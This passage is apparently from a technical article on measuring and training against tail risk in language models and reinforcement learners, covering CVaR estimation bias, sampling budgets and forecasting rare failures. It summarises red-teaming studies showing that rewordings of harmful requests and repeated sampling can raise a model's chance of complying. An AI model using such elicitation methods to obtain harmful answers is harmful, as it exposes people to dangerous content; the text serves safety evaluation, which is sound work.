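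|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| The prompt and the output | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| The user only | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |

A developer needs several users to rate each output to tell a bad sample from a wrong click, and several ratings from each user to tell a neglected user from a bad sample or a wrong click. Identifying neglected users is impossible if the dataset does not record who gave each rating. The dataset also needs enough users to include small groups. A random sample of 100 users contains, on average, one member of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, but more than a third of such samples contain none.

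### Averages and tails from a few samples

Even with repeats, small samples distort the prompt tail and the output tail in opposite directions. The table shows what a developer would find for model B at α = 1% with a very large number of prompts.

| Outputs per prompt | Apparent failure rate, worst 1% of prompts (true rate 1%) | Apparent failure rate, worst 1% of each prompt's outputs (true rate 100%) |
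|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 14% | 10% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 88% |

Small samples make the prompt tail look worse than it is, because prompts that happen to draw bad outputs rank at the bottom. They also make the output tail look better than it is, because most of them contain no failure. With one output per prompt, both figures equal model A's true values.

Adding more prompts does not remove the first distortion. For N coins tossed t times each, *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) gives an error of order 1/√t + 1/√N for using each coin's own average. If t stays at 10, the first term stays the same however large N becomes. Duchi and colleagues prove a similar bound for the worst-case average loss itself. With n inputs and m labels for each, the error is at most of order 1/(α√k), where k is the smaller of n and m. Halving this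 bound takes four times as many inputs and four times as many labels for each, or sixteen times as many labels in total.

A developer can check an estimate of the prompt tail with little extra sampling by picking the worst prompts using one set of outputs, then scoring new outputs for those prompts. The first scores make the tail look worse than it is, on average. The new scores average at or above the true tail value, because no group of prompts of that size has a lower true average. The true value therefore lies between the two results, apart from sampling error. For model B with ten outputs per prompt, the failure rate would drop from 14 to 1 per cent on the second scoring.

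For the output tail, the chance of seeing a failure with rate p at least once in n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a model misplaces the decimal point in a painkiller dose once in 1,000 answers, the error has a 0.8 per cent chance of appearing in eight outputs and a 3 per cent chance in 32. About 3,000 outputs are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. At α = 5%, eight outputs contain an average of 0.4 tail cases, so the estimated tail is the lowest of the eight scores. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that lowest score averages 0.11, while the true tail average is 0.025.

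This error always has the same sign because the threshold form of CVaR uses the threshold that gives the highest value, and in a small sample that choice partly fits the noise. Horwitz and colleagues point out that most risk measures have this kind of bias and that smaller training steps do not remove it. They correct for it during training with a second set of variables that tracks the bias and updates faster than the policy.

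### Similar prompts in place of repeats

Sometimes an input can't be repeated, for example when each input describes a different person. Duchi and colleagues handle this case by assuming that similar inputs have similar average losses.

Duchi and colleagues require the opponent in the weight form to vary the weights smoothly, so that nearby prompts get similar weights. With one output per prompt, an opponent free to weight each prompt separately would pick out exactly the observed failures, which gives the pooled tail. Under the smoothness requirement, the opponent cannot raise the weight of an isolated failure without also raising the weight of its successful neighbours, but it can still pick out a cluster of failures.

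Suppose the prompts that model A fails are the half-Welsh tenancy agreements, and a developer has 10,000 prompts with one output each. About 100 of the prompts are such agreements, and they account for all of A's failures, whereas model B fails on only about one of them. The developer can therefore tell the models apart by comparing outputs from similar prompts instead of sampling the same prompt repeatedly.

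The developer has to decide how smooth the weights must be. If they can change very abruptly, the method reduces to the pooled tail. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the inputs gain dimensions. With n examples and d dimensions, the error shrinks at best in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), so with ten dimensions, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues found that the method worked much better than this in their experiments, and suspect that the guarantee overstates the error.

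For language models, the smoothness assumption is doubtful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often open models comply with 309 harmful requests and with 25 rewordings of each. Rewordings with essentially the same meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but the most harmful rewording raised it to 19 per cent. A method that smooths over neighbouring prompts could average out that high probability.

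### Gradients for fixed and moving distributions

Data requirements also depend on whether training can change how often the tail cases occur. Training changes the probability of every output, but it cannot change how common a prompt is.

For the output tail, the training gradient for one prompt is

(1/α) · E over y of [ (r(x, y) − z) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], counting only outputs with r(x, y) ≤ z,

where z is the α-quantile of the scores and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the network's weights that makes output y more likely. The threshold z appears because the tail always has to contain a share α of the outputs. When a bad output becomes rarer, outputs that score about z move into the tail to fill the gap.

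If ten equally likely outputs score 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and α = 0.25, then z is 4. When training moves one percentage point of probability from the output scoring 1 to the output scoring 10, the tail contains one point less of score 1 and one point more of score 4. CVaR rises by 0.01 × (4 − 1)/0.25 = 0.12. Moving the probability to the output scoring 5 would have the same effect, so this gradient discourages bad outputs without favouring any particular good one.

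For the prompt tail, the gradient is

E over tail prompts x, and over y, of [ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where b can be any fixed number. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, prove this for meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to adapt to a task it cannot identify in advance. Their objective is CVaR over tasks of the average return on each task. A task can be a chatbot's user, one of their own examples, which makes the objective a user tail.

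In the proof, the policy does not affect how often each task occurs, so the worst tasks still make up a fraction α of the total when the policy changes. Tasks may still enter or leave the tail, but those at its edge have equal average returns, so a small swap has no effect. The proof assumes continuous returns, which rules out pass/fail scores.

The freedom to choose b matters because algorithms such as PPO reduce noise by subtracting a critic's prediction from each return. With a tail over outputs or whole episodes, any baseline other than z biases the gradient and can even reverse its direction. The critic doesn't introduce this bias when the tail is over tasks. The update also uses every run of a tail task, including the successful ones, so the agent learns what works on hard tasks.

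### Getting more tail cases from the same budget

Both gradients use only a small part of the data. At α = 5%, 20 episodes in a batch of 400 contribute to the update, and the variance of the gradient is about 20 times as high as it would be if all 400 came from the tail.

The earlier paper by Greenberg and colleagues, which introduced the guarded maze, describes a second problem called blindness to success. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the safe long route in up to half of its episodes. None of those episodes was among the worst 5 per cent, so the optimiser never used them and the agent did not learn the route. In most steps, every episode in the tail had the same return of −32, so the gradient was zero, which is known as a tail barrier.

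Larger batches make this worse. If a quarter of all episodes tie for the lowest score, a batch of 400 contains about 100 of them, far more than the 20 that fill the tail. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that the chance of a better episode entering the tail even once in a million steps is below one in ten million. The same calculation applies to a language model that fails a quarter of its pass/fail tests.

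Their solution has two parts. One is a gradual risk schedule, which starts with α at 1 and lowers it steadily until it reaches its target 80 per cent of the way through training. The other is oversampling of hard conditions:

1. draw a fifth of the conditions, such as the guard's presence and price, from their true distribution and the rest from an adjusted one;
2. run an episode under each set of conditions;
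3. refit the adjusted distribution to the conditions that produced the lowest returns;
4. update the policy on the tail, weighting each episode to undo the oversampling.

In the maze, the agent learned the risky short route when trained with the schedule alone, and with oversampling alone it still did not learn from its successful episodes. It learned the long route only when both were used. In a driving game where the car ahead rarely braked hard, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 per cent compared with standard training.

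Oversampling conditions corresponds to choosing harder prompts, which does little for failures that come from the policy's own sampling. Repeating the painkiller question would produce more wrong doses in total, but still only one per 1,000 answers. Searching over outputs, as in RePULSe by Zhao and colleagues, is better suited to sampling failures.

The 2023 work compares discarding easy tasks with oversampling hard ones. A simple filter ran every task but trained only on those with the lowest returns. RoML learned to draw harder tasks and trained on every task it drew. It raised the average return on the worst 5 per cent of tasks in all 18 experiments, and slightly raised the overall average in five. The filter did far worse than ordinary training on simulated cheetahs whose body mass varied between tasks. Its tail return was 38, compared with 1,072 for ordinary training and 1,259 for RoML.

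Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the filter failed because it left too little data in each batch. It may also have failed because the experiments ran each task only once per batch, although the theorem requires ranking tasks by their averages. The filter therefore selected unlucky runs as well as hard tasks, as a pooled tail does, and the proof that any baseline is safe no longer applied. RoML also ran each task once, but it fitted a smooth distribution over tasks, which combines evidence from similar ones. This approach requires tasks with a natural order, such as by body mass. Prompts have no such order, so a developer would first have to sort them by topic or place them in a meaningful space.

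### Measuring prompts and samples together

An evaluation that samples each prompt repeatedly can estimate a failure rate for every prompt and then study how those rates vary. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such rates to predict what will happen when a model receives many more prompts than its developer could test. They define three quantities:

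- worst-query risk, the highest failure rate among n prompts;
- behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a chosen level;
- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one output, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Models A and B have the same aggregate risk, a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure over 100 randomly drawn prompts. They differ in worst-query risk, which over 1,000 prompts is almost certainly 1 for A and is 0.01 for B. They also differ in the share of prompts that fail more than half the time, which is 1 per cent for A and zero for B.

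To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's failure rate p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 prompts to predict the worst-query risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time.

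Most of these tests avoided sampling by calculating the probability of one specific harmful text. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed one half. Sampling noise could distort this version of the method. Model B's true rate is 1 per cent on every prompt, but with 100 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, the ten highest measured rates (the worst 1 per cent) would average 4.4 per cent. The researchers checked the forecasts against rates from the same kind of sampling, so a good match does not rule out this distortion.

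Angell and colleagues build on this work with a way to estimate each prompt's rate using less compute. They first show how much checking only one output per prompt can miss. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that produced at least one harmful answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so it gives one fixed answer per request.

| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
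|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One method avoids drawing 10,000 outputs per prompt by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, made by adjusting the model's internal activations. Each harmful answer counts as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, so an answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. It needs access to the model's weights.

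Angell and colleagues then used the rates for 30 per cent of their reworded requests to predict the highest rate among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both parts. Predicting the rates for new requests would be a harder test.

With a limited budget, sampling more outputs per prompt means testing fewer prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested about 225 prompts with 100 outputs each at temperature 0, where sampling is least random, but only 20 each at temperature 0.8. Broadwater's reason is that failures appear sooner when outputs vary more. In a preliminary test, however, the failure rate rose only from about 5.5 per cent at temperature 0 to 7.6 per cent at temperature 1. This small rise hardly justifies using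 a fifth as many outputs. If a prompt fails 1 per cent of the time, 20 outputs have only an 18 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses its whole evaluation budget on prompts. The models answer with greedy decoding, so each prompt has one answer and the tail covers prompts alone. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, and searches for similar prompts with answers at least as extreme. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, four stages reach an event with probability one in 10,000. The method found very long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But it would miss most of the harmful answers in Angell and colleagues' table, because those appeared only when the models sampled their outputs.
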